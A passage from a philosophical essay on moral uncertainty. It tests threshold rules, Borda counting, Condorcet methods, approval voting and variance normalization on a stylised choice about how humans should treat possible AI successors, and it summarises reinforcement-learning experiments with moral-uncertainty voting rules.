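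| Machine that may kill everyone | 0.001% | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| Kill, with 0.05 credence in the rights theory | 5% | 5% | 400 million |

With *t* at 10%, a threshold per person permits all three. A threshold on the total forbids only the policy. It would reject a program with 80,000 expected violations but allow one with 400 million, because it depends on how likely a violation is, not on how many there would be. Kill resembles the soldier's second tactic, in which the people in the building are either all civilians or all combatants, and Huemer's objection to that case applies here on a far larger scale. A threshold can protect humanity only from someone whose credence in the rights theory is high enough to reach it, no matter how many people would be killed.

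### Acceptable to whom, and for what reasons

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks that probabilities and credences are too narrow a basis for deciding which risks are acceptable. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel 2025) collects other standards from the ethics of risk. One is whether people have consented to the risk. Another, proposed by Sven Ove Hansson, is whether the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of everyone exposed to it. Others are whether anyone could repair or compensate for the harm, and whether imposing the risk gives one party arbitrary power over another.

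These standards explain differences that thresholds miss. The policy with 80,000 expected deaths might be a road network or vaccination campaign that leaves each person better off on the whole. Under Kill, the victims get nothing and aren't asked for their consent, and nobody is left to compensate. These objections apply whether the chance of a violation is above or below 10%.

A decision-maker can also be unsure which standard of acceptable risk is correct. Van de Poel considers a government that must choose between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory that favors the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. With his illustrative scores, MEC recommends the full lockdown, which scores 31 points against 26 for each of the other options. Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest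 score is highest, recommends no lockdown, because the other two options score so low under the libertarian theory.

He rejects both rules. MEC assumes that the theories share a scale, and maximin lets a theory with 20% credence determine the choice. His more original complaint about MEC is that officials who impose risks on the public owe it moral reasons, such as that people consented or that everyone benefits, and a government that used MEC could only point to the calculation. This complaint is clearly forceful if the calculation recommends Kill. But a defender of MEC could answer that "we might be wrong about your rights, and being wrong would be terrible" is itself a moral reason, and one that most people would understand.

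Van de Poel would have officials treat moral uncertainty as one consideration among others from the start, and look for a position that fits their principles and their judgments about cases. Uncertainty can then itself be a reason to, for example, learn more before acting or prefer decisions that people can later adjust. Both reasons count heavily against Kill and Displace, which nobody could undo. They are less decisive in the choice between Share and Humans only. A world without successors could still build them later, but a world that had handed over most of its resources might be unable to take them back.

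He suggests testing a decision by imagining its possible results, looking back on them from the standpoint of different moral theories, and trying to avoid any result that is unacceptable under a credible theory. Kill fails this test if the rights theory is credible. Humans only may also fail, since it scores 10 out of a possible 100 under the impartial theory. The test still requires deciding how credible a theory must be to rule out a result, which brings back the problem of where to set a threshold.

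## Ranking the options with the Borda rule

A voting rule uses only the decision-maker's credence in each theory and the order in which that theory ranks the options. The decision-maker therefore doesn't have to set a threshold or a penalty, or work out how bad it would be to violate a right.

MacAskill and colleagues take this idea from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. In their analogy, each moral theory is a voter, and the decision-maker's credence in it is the weight of its vote, much as larger states have more votes in the European Council. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) corresponds to adding up everyone's welfare, which economists can do only if they can measure welfare and compare it between people. When they can't, a group can still decide by voting, and MacAskill and colleagues propose using a vote for moral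 theories that only rank the options.

Their example of such a theory is Kant's. On their reading, murder is worse than lying for Kant, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. The reason is technical. We usually measure gaps in value by looking at how a theory ranks gambles. If saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two, then saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. This method works only if the ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B.

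Suppose A is saving a life, B is doing nothing and C is committing a murder. For an absolutist who refuses any chance of murder, every gamble that includes C is worse than B, and a gamble that leaves C out is simply A, which is better than B. No gamble is equal to B, so there is nothing to measure the gaps with. (Theories that stay close to common sense often break other axioms of expected utility.)

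The Borda rule counts only how each theory ranks the options, so an absolute ban can't overwhelm the other theories. It counts only as a last-place ranking among four options.

### Julia's verdict

The simplest kind of election counts only first-place rankings. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate its flaw with the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction, and if she acquits him, it will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely.

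| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Convicting an innocent man has the most first places, so it wins whether Julia follows her favorite theory or picks the option most likely to be best. But she is 65% confident that convicting is the worst thing she could do, and certain that a retrial is at least second best. It seems clear that she should order the retrial. Counting first places would also be bad for Share, since only the rights theory ranks it first, and even there it ties with the "Humans only" option.

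Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which compare the options two at a time and choose any option that beats each of the others. In Julia's case, a retrial beats a conviction by 65 to 35 and an acquittal by 69 to 31, so these methods correctly choose a retrial.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. In another of their cases, a manager has 30% credence in a theory that ranks three job applicants A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. Here A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. It chooses C, which loses to B by 60 to 40, because A and B each lose once by 70 to 30.

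MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject all Condorcet methods because these methods violate *Updating Consistency*, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the decision worse according to that theory. This condition matters more for moral uncertainty than for elections, because people often revise their moral credences, whereas a voter's weight seldom changes between counts.

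In their counterexample, Jane, a military commander, has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go ahead moderately armed (C) or go ahead heavily armed (D). She divides her credence among five theories, then hears new arguments for the fifth.

| Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
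| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before Jane's update, D wins under Simpson–Kramer because its largest defeat, 10 to 6, is smaller than any other option's largest defeat. After the update, D loses to C by 14 to 6, while B's largest defeat is only 11 to 9, so B wins. Jane's increased confidence in a theory that ranks D above B has therefore changed the winner from D to B. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method can fail in this way.

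### The credence-weighted Borda score

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues adopt instead comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century contemporary of Condorcet. For a single theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. To get the option's credence-weighted Borda score, multiply its score on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results:

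B(*A*) = *c*₁ × B₁(*A*) + *c*₂ × B₂(*A*) + … + *c*ₙ × Bₙ(*A*)

The option with the highest total is the most appropriate. For Julia, a retrial scores 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68, an acquittal scores −0.08 and a conviction scores −0.6. For Jane, the winner correctly changes from A to D, since the theory that gained credence ranks D second and A last.

Choosing between Condorcet methods and the Borda rule is like choosing the better of two tennis players. One wins every match of a tournament, but only on a tiebreak in the final set, while the other loses to the first by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. Condorcet methods favor the first player and the Borda rule favors the second. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it is obvious who should win, so they rely on general principles as well as cases.

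One of these principles is Updating Consistency. Among the commonly discussed voting rules, only scoring rules satisfy it. These give an option a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Counting first places is also a scoring rule, with points only for first place. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called *Cancellation*. It requires all options to be equally appropriate if, for every pair, the decision-maker thinks each option is as likely as the other to be better.

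Cancellation is easier to doubt. Suppose someone has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, and 50% in a theory that reverses this ranking. Cancellation makes all three options equally appropriate, but B looks like the sensible compromise because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B is a kind of risk aversion, and that anyone who is risk-neutral when using MEC should be risk-neutral here too.

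Under the Borda rule, a middle option cannot win outright against two opposite rankings. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill imagines having 80% credence in a Kantian theory that ranks the options A, B, C and 20% in a contractualist theory that ranks them C, B, A. A wins with these credences, C would win if they were reversed, and all three would tie at 50% each. The worked case also contains a pair of opposite rankings.

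### The result for Kill, Displace, Share and Humans only

The impartial and special-obligation theories rank the four options in opposite orders, so they assign the same scores in reverse. The rights theory ranks Share and Humans joint first, so each gets only +2.

| Option | Impartial theory | Special-obligation theory | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Displace | +1 | −1 | −1 |
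| Share | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Humans only | −3 | +3 | +2 |

With credence *p* in the impartial theory and (1 − *p*)/2 in each of the others, the totals are:

- Kill: 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3
- Displace: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- Share: −*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 − 2.5*p*
- Humans only: −3*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 − 5.5*p*

The Humans only option beats Share when 2.5 − 5.5*p* is greater than 1.5 − 2.5*p*, which is when *p* is below one third. Kill beats Share when 6*p* − 3 is greater than 1.5 − 2.5*p*, which is when *p* is above 9/17, or about 0.53. Share wins between those two points, and Displace doesn't win at any value of *p*.

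| Credence in the impartial theory | Kill | Displace | Share | Humans only | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Humans only |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Share |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Share |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | Kill |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.75 | −2.45 | Kill |

The prohibition affects the result by creating a range of *p* in which Share wins. Without the rights theory, only the two opposite rankings would remain, and the decision would be Humans only for *p* below one half and Kill for *p* above it.

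But even a large credence in the ban on killing has only a small influence. If *r* is the credence in the rights theory, Kill beats Share whenever *p* is above 1/2 + *r*/8, however the decision-maker divides the remaining credence. For someone with 56% credence in the impartial theory and 44% in an absolute ban on killing, Kill scores 0.36 and Share scores 0.32, so under the Borda rule they should exterminate humanity. That is hard to accept, because the rule, unlike the infinite penalty with its excessive weight on the ban, seems to give the ban far too little weight.

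The Borda rule is also harsher on humans here than MEC would be with no penalty for violating rights. On the stipulated scores and scale, MEC ranks Share above Kill until *p* reaches 0.8. At 0.6, Share scores 70 and Kill scores 60. The rules differ because the Borda rule does not account for the sizes of the gaps between options. On the impartial theory, moving from Kill to Share loses an eighth as much value as moving from Share to Humans only, but it loses twice as many Borda points, 4 instead of 2, only because Displace ranks between Kill and Share.

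MacAskill and colleagues would agree that this misuses their rule. They reject the Borda rule for theories that measure how much better one option is than another. In their example, one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them 0, 90 and 100. The middle option is nearly best on both theories, but with equal credence in each, the Borda rule gives a three-way tie. The impartial and special-obligation theories have the same pattern, with Share close to the top on both.

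One remedy is the staged approach that Tarsney prefers. MEC first combines the impartial and special-obligation theories, and a Borda count then ranks the options. Under this approach, Share wins when *p* is between one ninth and 0.8, and Kill wins only above 0.8. This is a much better result for someone who accepts the scale.

MacAskill and colleagues considered a procedure of this kind and gave it up because it violates Updating Consistency. Suppose a decision-maker has these credences:

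| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (ranks only) | 4/9 | best | second | worst |
| Second | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second and third theories share a scale and together favor C. Their combined credence is 5/9, so C wins the second stage. If the decision-maker now drops the second theory, the first theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins, even though the dropped theory ranks A first.

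Their preferred alternative rescales scores to have equal variance, then combines everything in one step. But as Tarsney points out, that method also violates Updating Consistency when the decision-maker is unsure about facts as well as morality. This weakens the case against Condorcet methods and two-stage ranking, because the main objection to both also applies to the rule meant to replace them.

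### A second way to kill everyone

At *p* = 0.5, Share wins with a score of 0.25, and Kill scores 0. Suppose we add a fifth option, Kill slowly, which delays the successors a little. The impartial theory ranks it just below Kill. The other two theories rank it equal to Kill, since everyone dies either way.

| Option | Impartial theory (0.5) | Special-obligation theory (0.25) | Rights theory (0.25) | New total | Old total |
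|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | +4 | −3 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kill slowly | +2 | −3 | −3 | −0.5 | n/a |
| Displace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | −2 | +2 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Humans only | −4 | +4 | +3 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Kill now wins by 0.5 to 0.25, even though the decision-maker has learned nothing about morality and no theory prefers the new option to Kill. The new option matters only because Kill gains a point for beating it on the impartial theory and loses nothing for tying with it on the others. Share beats the new option on two theories and loses to it on one, and at these credences the gains and losses cancel out.

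Adding more variants of Kill lowers the threshold further. With ten ways of killing on the list, each slightly less efficient than the one before, Kill wins at any *p* above about 0.38, and with enough of them it wins at any *p* above one third. The threshold rises to 0.58 if the fifth option is instead a slightly less productive version of Share that the other two theories rank equal to Share.

Voting theorists know this problem well. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) calls the Borda rule highly and implausibly sensitive to "clones" (minor variants of an option) and to options that are worse for everyone.

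MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with a runaway trolley that a bystander can divert by flicking a switch. On one set of credences flicking the switch is the most appropriate option, but if the switch can go either left or right, the Borda rule recommends doing nothing. Their solution is to give each option a size, called a *measure*, with all the sizes adding up to 1. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If flicking the switch has a size of 1/3, flicking it left and flicking it right might have 1/6 each. Dividing the option then changes nothing. (A measure also allows the rule to handle infinitely many options, such as every possible way of dividing the world's resources, because infinitely many sizes can add up to a finite total.)

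This works perfectly when the variants are equally good on every theory, as the two ways of flicking the switch are. It works less well for Kill slowly, which is slightly worse than Kill on the impartial theory. Suppose each of the original four options has a size of 1/4, and Kill and Kill slowly get 1/8 each. At *p* = 0.5 the scores are:

- Kill: 0.5 × 7/8 − 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.0625
- Share: −0.5 × 1/4 + 0.25 × 1/4 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.0625

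So Kill and Share tie. Share wins if Kill keeps more than half of the original quarter, and Kill wins if it keeps less. The measure does limit the effect of dividing options, since no division can now bring Kill's break-even credence below about 0.47. But whether to exterminate humanity can still depend on how someone divides one quarter between two ways of doing it, and it is hard to think of a fact that would make one division correct. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep the rule from depending on irrelevant features of the situation.

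Nehring's remedy is to let the weights depend on how the voters rank the options. For example, if an option that no theory ranks first had no weight, adding "Kill slowly" would not help "Kill". This would at least give a reason for the weights, but it requires a different rule from the one MacAskill and colleagues defend.

### Contraction Consistency

In the same case, the Borda rule violates a more general principle called *Contraction Consistency*. This principle requires that if some options are removed from a list, and none of them was among the most appropriate, then the most appropriate options stay the same. Kill wins when there are five options, but Share wins if Kill slowly is removed. The rule also violates the principle in the manager's decision, where C wins when all three applicants are available, but B beats C by 60 to 40 if A withdraws.

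MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this objection is. They could avoid it with what they call the Broad version of their rule, which scores each option against every conceivable option, but nobody could work out where Share ranks among all conceivable acts. They tentatively prefer the Narrow version, which scores each option against only the available ones, and they answer the two main arguments for Contraction Consistency.

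The first argument is that violating it exposes people to a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started. MacAskill and colleagues doubt arguments of this kind and cite work by Arif Ahmed. The second argument is that violating it encourages tactical voting. A voter who prefers applicant A might pretend to prefer B in order to keep C out. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories are not agents and cannot misreport their rankings, so a decision-maker who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only themselves.

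This is a good answer about voters, but it doesn't cover whoever writes the list. Replacement would be a collective decision, and some official or company would draft the options. An advocate of Kill could list ten versions of it without lying about any moral theory. A government that used the Borda rule would need safeguards against this, but the rule's only safeguard is the measure, which the people drafting the options would presumably have to set.

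### Ranks as hidden measurements

The sensitivity to extra options may be a symptom of a deeper problem. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, argues that the Borda rule "cardinalizes" ordinal theories, meaning that it treats their rankings as measurements in which every step is the same size. If a theory really only ranks options and doesn't define the size of the differences between them, equal steps misrepresent it just as unequal ones would. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney argued that Borda counting is non-arbitrary only if the ranks are rough evidence of hidden quantities behind the rankings.

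A well-known defense of the Borda rule in voting theory supports this diagnosis. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Maskin argues against Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin objects that this prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. His weaker condition also lets the collective ranking depend on how many options each voter places between the two, and the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies both this condition and some standard axioms. Counting the options in between is reasonable when the voters are people, because someone who ranks five candidates between their favorite and yours probably cares a good deal about the difference.

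Inferring strength of preference from the number of options ranked between two others is much less reasonable for a theory that has no strengths of preference, because that number is then not evidence of anything. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible use of ordinal voting rules because moral theories may be intrinsically ordinal, with psychological strength of preference irrelevant. Even when a theory does have real quantities, ranks can be poor evidence of them. For example, the impartial theory ranks Displace between Kill and Share, although all three are within 10 points of one another.

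MacAskill and colleagues could reply that any way of combining rankings has to treat the steps between ranks in some way, and that treating them as equal is impartial. This is a fair defense of the Borda rule as a compromise, but it doesn't show that the rule is better than a compromise that never turns ranks into scores.

Tarsney's alternative, a Condorcet method of that second kind, uses the *uncovered set*. Option A covers option B if A beats B head to head, beats every option that B beats, and loses only to options that also beat B. The decision-maker may choose any option that no other option covers. Tarsney argues that this rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods.

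In the worked case, the uncovered set usually contains a single option, because one option beats all the others. When *p* is below one third, that option is Humans only. It is Share when *p* is between one third and one half, and Kill when *p* is above one half. Adding the option Kill slowly, or even a hundred versions of it, doesn't change these results.

The method therefore removes the incentive to pad the list, but it has two drawbacks. First, once the impartial theory has more than half the credence, it alone determines the decision, as it did under the median. The Borda rule prevents this only until the credence reaches 0.53, so little protection is lost. Second, the uncovered set can leave the choice open. In the manager's case no applicant covers another, so the rule permits hiring any of them, even though the theory supporting C is the most credible.

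### Options that a theory doesn't compare

All these calculations assume that each theory can rank every pair of options. MacAskill (2014) makes the same assumption while developing his general account in *Normative Uncertainty*, and leaves theories with gaps in their rankings for later. In 2024 Lee Elkin argued that such gaps create problems for the Borda approach, and that an extension meant to handle them fails.

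The rights theory may well have a gap of this kind. Instead of ranking Share and Humans only equally, it might not compare them at all. Counting the options below and above gives both a score of +2 in either case, so the difference seems harmless. It stops being harmless when someone adds Share Plus, which is like Share but gives humans slightly stronger legal protection. Suppose the theory ranks Share Plus above Share but doesn't compare either of them with Humans only. The scores are then:

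| Option | Options below | Options above | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share Plus | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Humans only | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Share | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The Borda count places "Humans only" between two options, although under the theory it is incomparable with both. Both comparisons come from the scoring method, and they could decide the outcome if credence in the theory is high enough.

Elkin proposes *approval voting* instead. Voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Under moral uncertainty, an option's score is the total credence in the theories that approve it. A theory can approve both Share and Humans only without comparing them, so gaps in its ranking no longer matter. The procedure is also simpler than a Borda count.

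The Borda rule also works for a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Tarsney suggests that this sorting may be the essential task of any moral theory, and ranking optional. If the rights theory is like this, it permits Share and Humans only and forbids the other two, without implying that Kill is worse than Displace. The Borda rule can still give it scores of +2, +2, −2 and −2. But Kill's score on the theory then rises from −3 to −2, so Kill beats Share whenever *p* is above 0.5 instead of 0.53. The theory therefore gives people slightly less protection from being killed, only because it doesn't rank the two violations.

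A ranking can also lose the prohibition altogether. In his thesis, MacAskill treats an option as permissible, according to a theory, if no available option is more choiceworthy. Suppose the only options are Kill and Displace. The rights theory as originally described ranks Displace first, so on this definition it permits taking everything humans own. Most believers in rights would say that both acts are forbidden and that one is worse. (Some philosophers deny that all of a person's options can be wrong, and they would accept the definition.)

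Approval voting keeps the line between permitted and forbidden options, but it requires every other theory to have one too. Strictly speaking, the impartial theory approves only its best option, Kill. The middle column gives the scores if the special-obligation theory also approves only its best option, Humans only. The last column gives the scores if both theories approve every option they score at 80 or more.

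| Option | Approve only the best | Approve scores of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | *p* | *p* |
| Displace | 0 | *p* |
| Share | (1 − *p*)/2 | 1 |
| Humans only | 1 − *p* | 1 − *p* |

With the strict line, Share can never win. Humans wins only when *p* is below one half and Kill wins when it is above, which repeats the mistake that would have led Julia to convict an innocent man. With the generous line, all three theories approve of Share, and it wins at every credence short of certainty, even when *p* is 0.99. The choice between Share and Kill therefore depends on whether an impartialist can approve of a future with nine-tenths of the greatest possible value. A relaxed impartialist might, but they would no longer hold the impartial theory as defined. The generous line also requires scores, which a theory that only ranks options doesn't have.

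A rights theorist may object to ranking Kill as an option at all. If prohibitions limit what people may choose from, it is natural to remove Kill and Displace before counting the votes. The impartial theory would then favor Share, the special-obligation theory would favor Humans only, and Share would win whenever *p* was above one third. But removing every option that some theory forbids brings back the veto, and with it the problem of Doug's lie.

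## Giving each theory equal influence, and bargaining between theories

According to the impartial theory, sharing the world loses only a tenth of the achievable value, but the Borda rule doesn't reflect this because it uses only ranks. Other rules normalize each theory's scores, changing only their scale, so that no theory gains influence just by using large numbers.

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed one way to give moral theories equal influence. His method rescales each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with the new scores. Under this *range normalization*, a theory that originally scored its options from 0 to 1 has the same range as one that scored them from 0 to a billion.

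### The case for equal say

Fairness between theories sounds like an odd goal, since a theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can. If one theory implies that little is at stake, a decision-maker should presumably take that into account. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where theories share a scale. They argue for giving theories "equal say" only when the theories have no common scale, because any choice of unit would then favor one side.

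They illustrate this with two kinds of utilitarianism, which maximize total and average welfare respectively. Suppose we set the unit so that the two agree about a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, helping one person then adds as much to the total as before but almost nothing to the average, so the total view determines nearly every choice. If we instead set the unit in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines nearly every choice in a world of billions. If neither unit is correct, it seems reasonable to look for one that doesn't determine in advance which view prevails.

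Lockhart thought that equalizing theories' ranges would give them equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues object that it gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option into one of two classes. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism with limits, on which nothing is better than saving ten billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If the ranges are equal across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

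The variance depends on all of a theory's scores, whereas the range depends only on the highest and lowest. The variance is the average of the squared differences between each score and the theory's average score. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a typical score is from the average. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that giving every theory the same variance is the most plausible way to give every theory equal influence.

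One argument for this is that a theory that scores all options equally never affects a decision, so we can measure another theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the two options. The theories with uniform scores form a diagonal line. Any other theory's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, and the same is true with more options, so theories have equal influence in this sense only if their scores have equal variance.

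Another argument for variance normalization uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote changes the result of an election. Suppose you don't yet know how you will divide your credence among the theories. They have equal influence if a tiny increase in your credence in any one of them would be expected to improve your decision by the same amount, as measured by the theory that gained credence. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof that only variance normalization meets this condition, if the same scores are used to measure the improvement and to make the decision.

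### Normalizing the worked case

Variance normalization requires numerical scores, but the rights theory so far only ranks the options. Suppose it assigns 0 to both Share and Humans only, −50 to Displace and −100 to Kill. Multiplying all these scores by a million wouldn't change the normalized values. The decision-maker still has to judge how bad dispossession is compared with killing, but no longer has to compare either with a loss of welfare.

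The impartial theory's scores of 100, 98, 90 and 10 average 74.5, with a standard deviation of about 37.4. Kill is 25.5 points above the average, so its normalized score is 25.5/37.4, or 0.68. The same calculation gives the other normalized scores.

| Option | Impartial theory | Special-obligation theory | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 0.68 | −1.10 | −1.51 |
| Displace | 0.63 | −0.87 | −0.30 |
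| Share | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Humans only | −1.72 | 1.21 | 0.90 |

With credence *p* in the impartial theory and (1 − *p*)/2 in each of the others, the totals are as follows.

| Credence in the impartial theory | Kill | Displace | Share | Humans only | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.20 | −0.52 | 0.81 | 0.92 | Humans only |
| 0.4 | −0.51 | −0.10 | 0.66 | −0.05 | Share |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −1.44 | Displace |
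| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 | −1.58 | Kill |

The winning option is Humans only when *p* is below about 0.10, Share from there up to about 0.87, Displace up to about 0.93, and Kill above that. Under the Borda rule, Kill already wins at 0.53. The difference comes mostly from the impartial theory. On its normalized scale, Share scores 0.27 below Kill, and Humans only scores 2.14 below Share, so the theory has little influence on the choice between Share and Kill and a great deal on the choice between Humans only and Share.

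Range normalization gives almost the same thresholds here. Share wins up to about 0.81 if we equalize the distance from the average score to the best score, and up to about 0.90 if we equalize the distance from the average to the worst. So the choice of statistic matters less here than one might expect from the debate about it.

An absolute prohibition does not fit into any of these methods. If Kill has a score of minus infinity, the rights theory has no finite average or variance, so its scores cannot be normalized. Even a very large finite penalty does not rule out Kill. If the penalty grows without limit while Displace stays at −50, Kill's normalized score on the rights theory never falls below −1.73, and Kill still wins when *p* is above about 0.96. Displace also starts to win at a lower *p*, 0.79 instead of 0.87, because the theory has a fixed amount of influence and a larger penalty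 on killing leaves less of it to protect people's property.

### Which options to count

A theory's variance depends on which options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues give options sizes when they use the Borda rule, and those sizes also keep a theory's variance the same when someone divides one option into two. They don't help when options are really added or removed.

Suppose the successors already exist, so Humans only is no longer available. The impartial theory's remaining scores are 100, 98 and 90, and normalization scales up these small differences until they count as much as the other theories' large ones. Now suppose Humans only is available again and there is a fifth option, Torment, in which successors take over and every human and machine lives in misery. Torment scores −1,000 on the impartial theory and −100 on each of the other two. No theory ranks Torment above any other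 option.

| Available options | Humans only wins | Share wins | Displace wins | Kill wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| The same without Humans only | n/a | below 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.62 | above 0.62 |
| Share and Kill alone | n/a | below 0.50 | n/a | above 0.50 |
| The original four and Torment | below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |

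The second row shows a serious problem. A government with a credence of 0.5 in the impartial theory would choose Share from the original four options and build the successors. Once they existed, the same rule and credences would require it to dispossess humanity. A government that foresaw this could not rely on its own promise to share.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original proposal by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord equalizes variance over all *possible* options. This avoids the reversal because the exchange rate between theories stays the same from one decision to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, so the variance exists only if someone assigns them sizes, and any assignment may be arbitrary. The method also gives no usable threshold for Kill, since nobody could do the calculation for every conceivable act. MacAskill and colleagues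 therefore tentatively count only the available options, as they do with the Borda rule.

Range normalization has a similar difficulty. Andrew Sepielli pointed out that if it measures each theory's range over only the available options, it trades off the same two theories differently in different decisions, which can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below an alternative. If it measures the range over all possible options, it can't be applied to a theory such as classical utilitarianism, which has no best or worst score.

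The sensitivity to options nobody would choose may be impossible to remove. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization unaffected by irrelevant options either lets one theory dictate the result or sometimes selects an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative.

### Voting among theories in learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested some of these rules by training software agents through trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading toward *X* people, and the agent can walk to a switch that diverts it toward one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only those the agent harms by intervening.

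In one method, called Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to use for or against actions, and learns how to use them by competing with the other theory. When there was only one decision, each theory used all its votes on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether *X* was 2 or much larger. When the agent also faced a second trolley with an unknown number of people on the track, the theories began to save votes for decisions with higher stakes.

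In another experiment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people as a compromise, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert toward two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artifacts, agents using Nash voting never diverted the trolley. Agents using variance normalization diverted it whenever the two credences were fairly close, and more readily as *X* increased. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over the situations an agent expected to face, instead of calculating it separately for each choice. A theory could therefore have more influence when more was at stake according to that theory, even in a choice between two actions.

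But adding a "doomsday" button that no theory recommended pressing changed what these agents did. Pressing it scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. The −300 was so extreme that normalization shrank the differences between utilitarianism's scores for the other options, and agents more often let the trolley run on. With ten people on the track, for example, the agent diverts the trolley toward the bystander if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%, but adding the button raises that threshold to 77%. The button did not affect Nash voting in this experiment.

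These were small demonstrations, and Ecoffet and Lehman did not claim to have found the best rule. They expected different rules to suit different purposes, since no rule could have every desirable property. Later research on morally uncertain machines has tried other approaches. Szabo and colleagues proposed a trimmed mean in 2023, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* ranked theories by credence in 2025.

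### Dividing resources by credence

Normalization still ends with one set of scores and one winner. People who disagree often divide what they have or make a deal instead. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant build a theory of moral uncertainty on this idea in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025).

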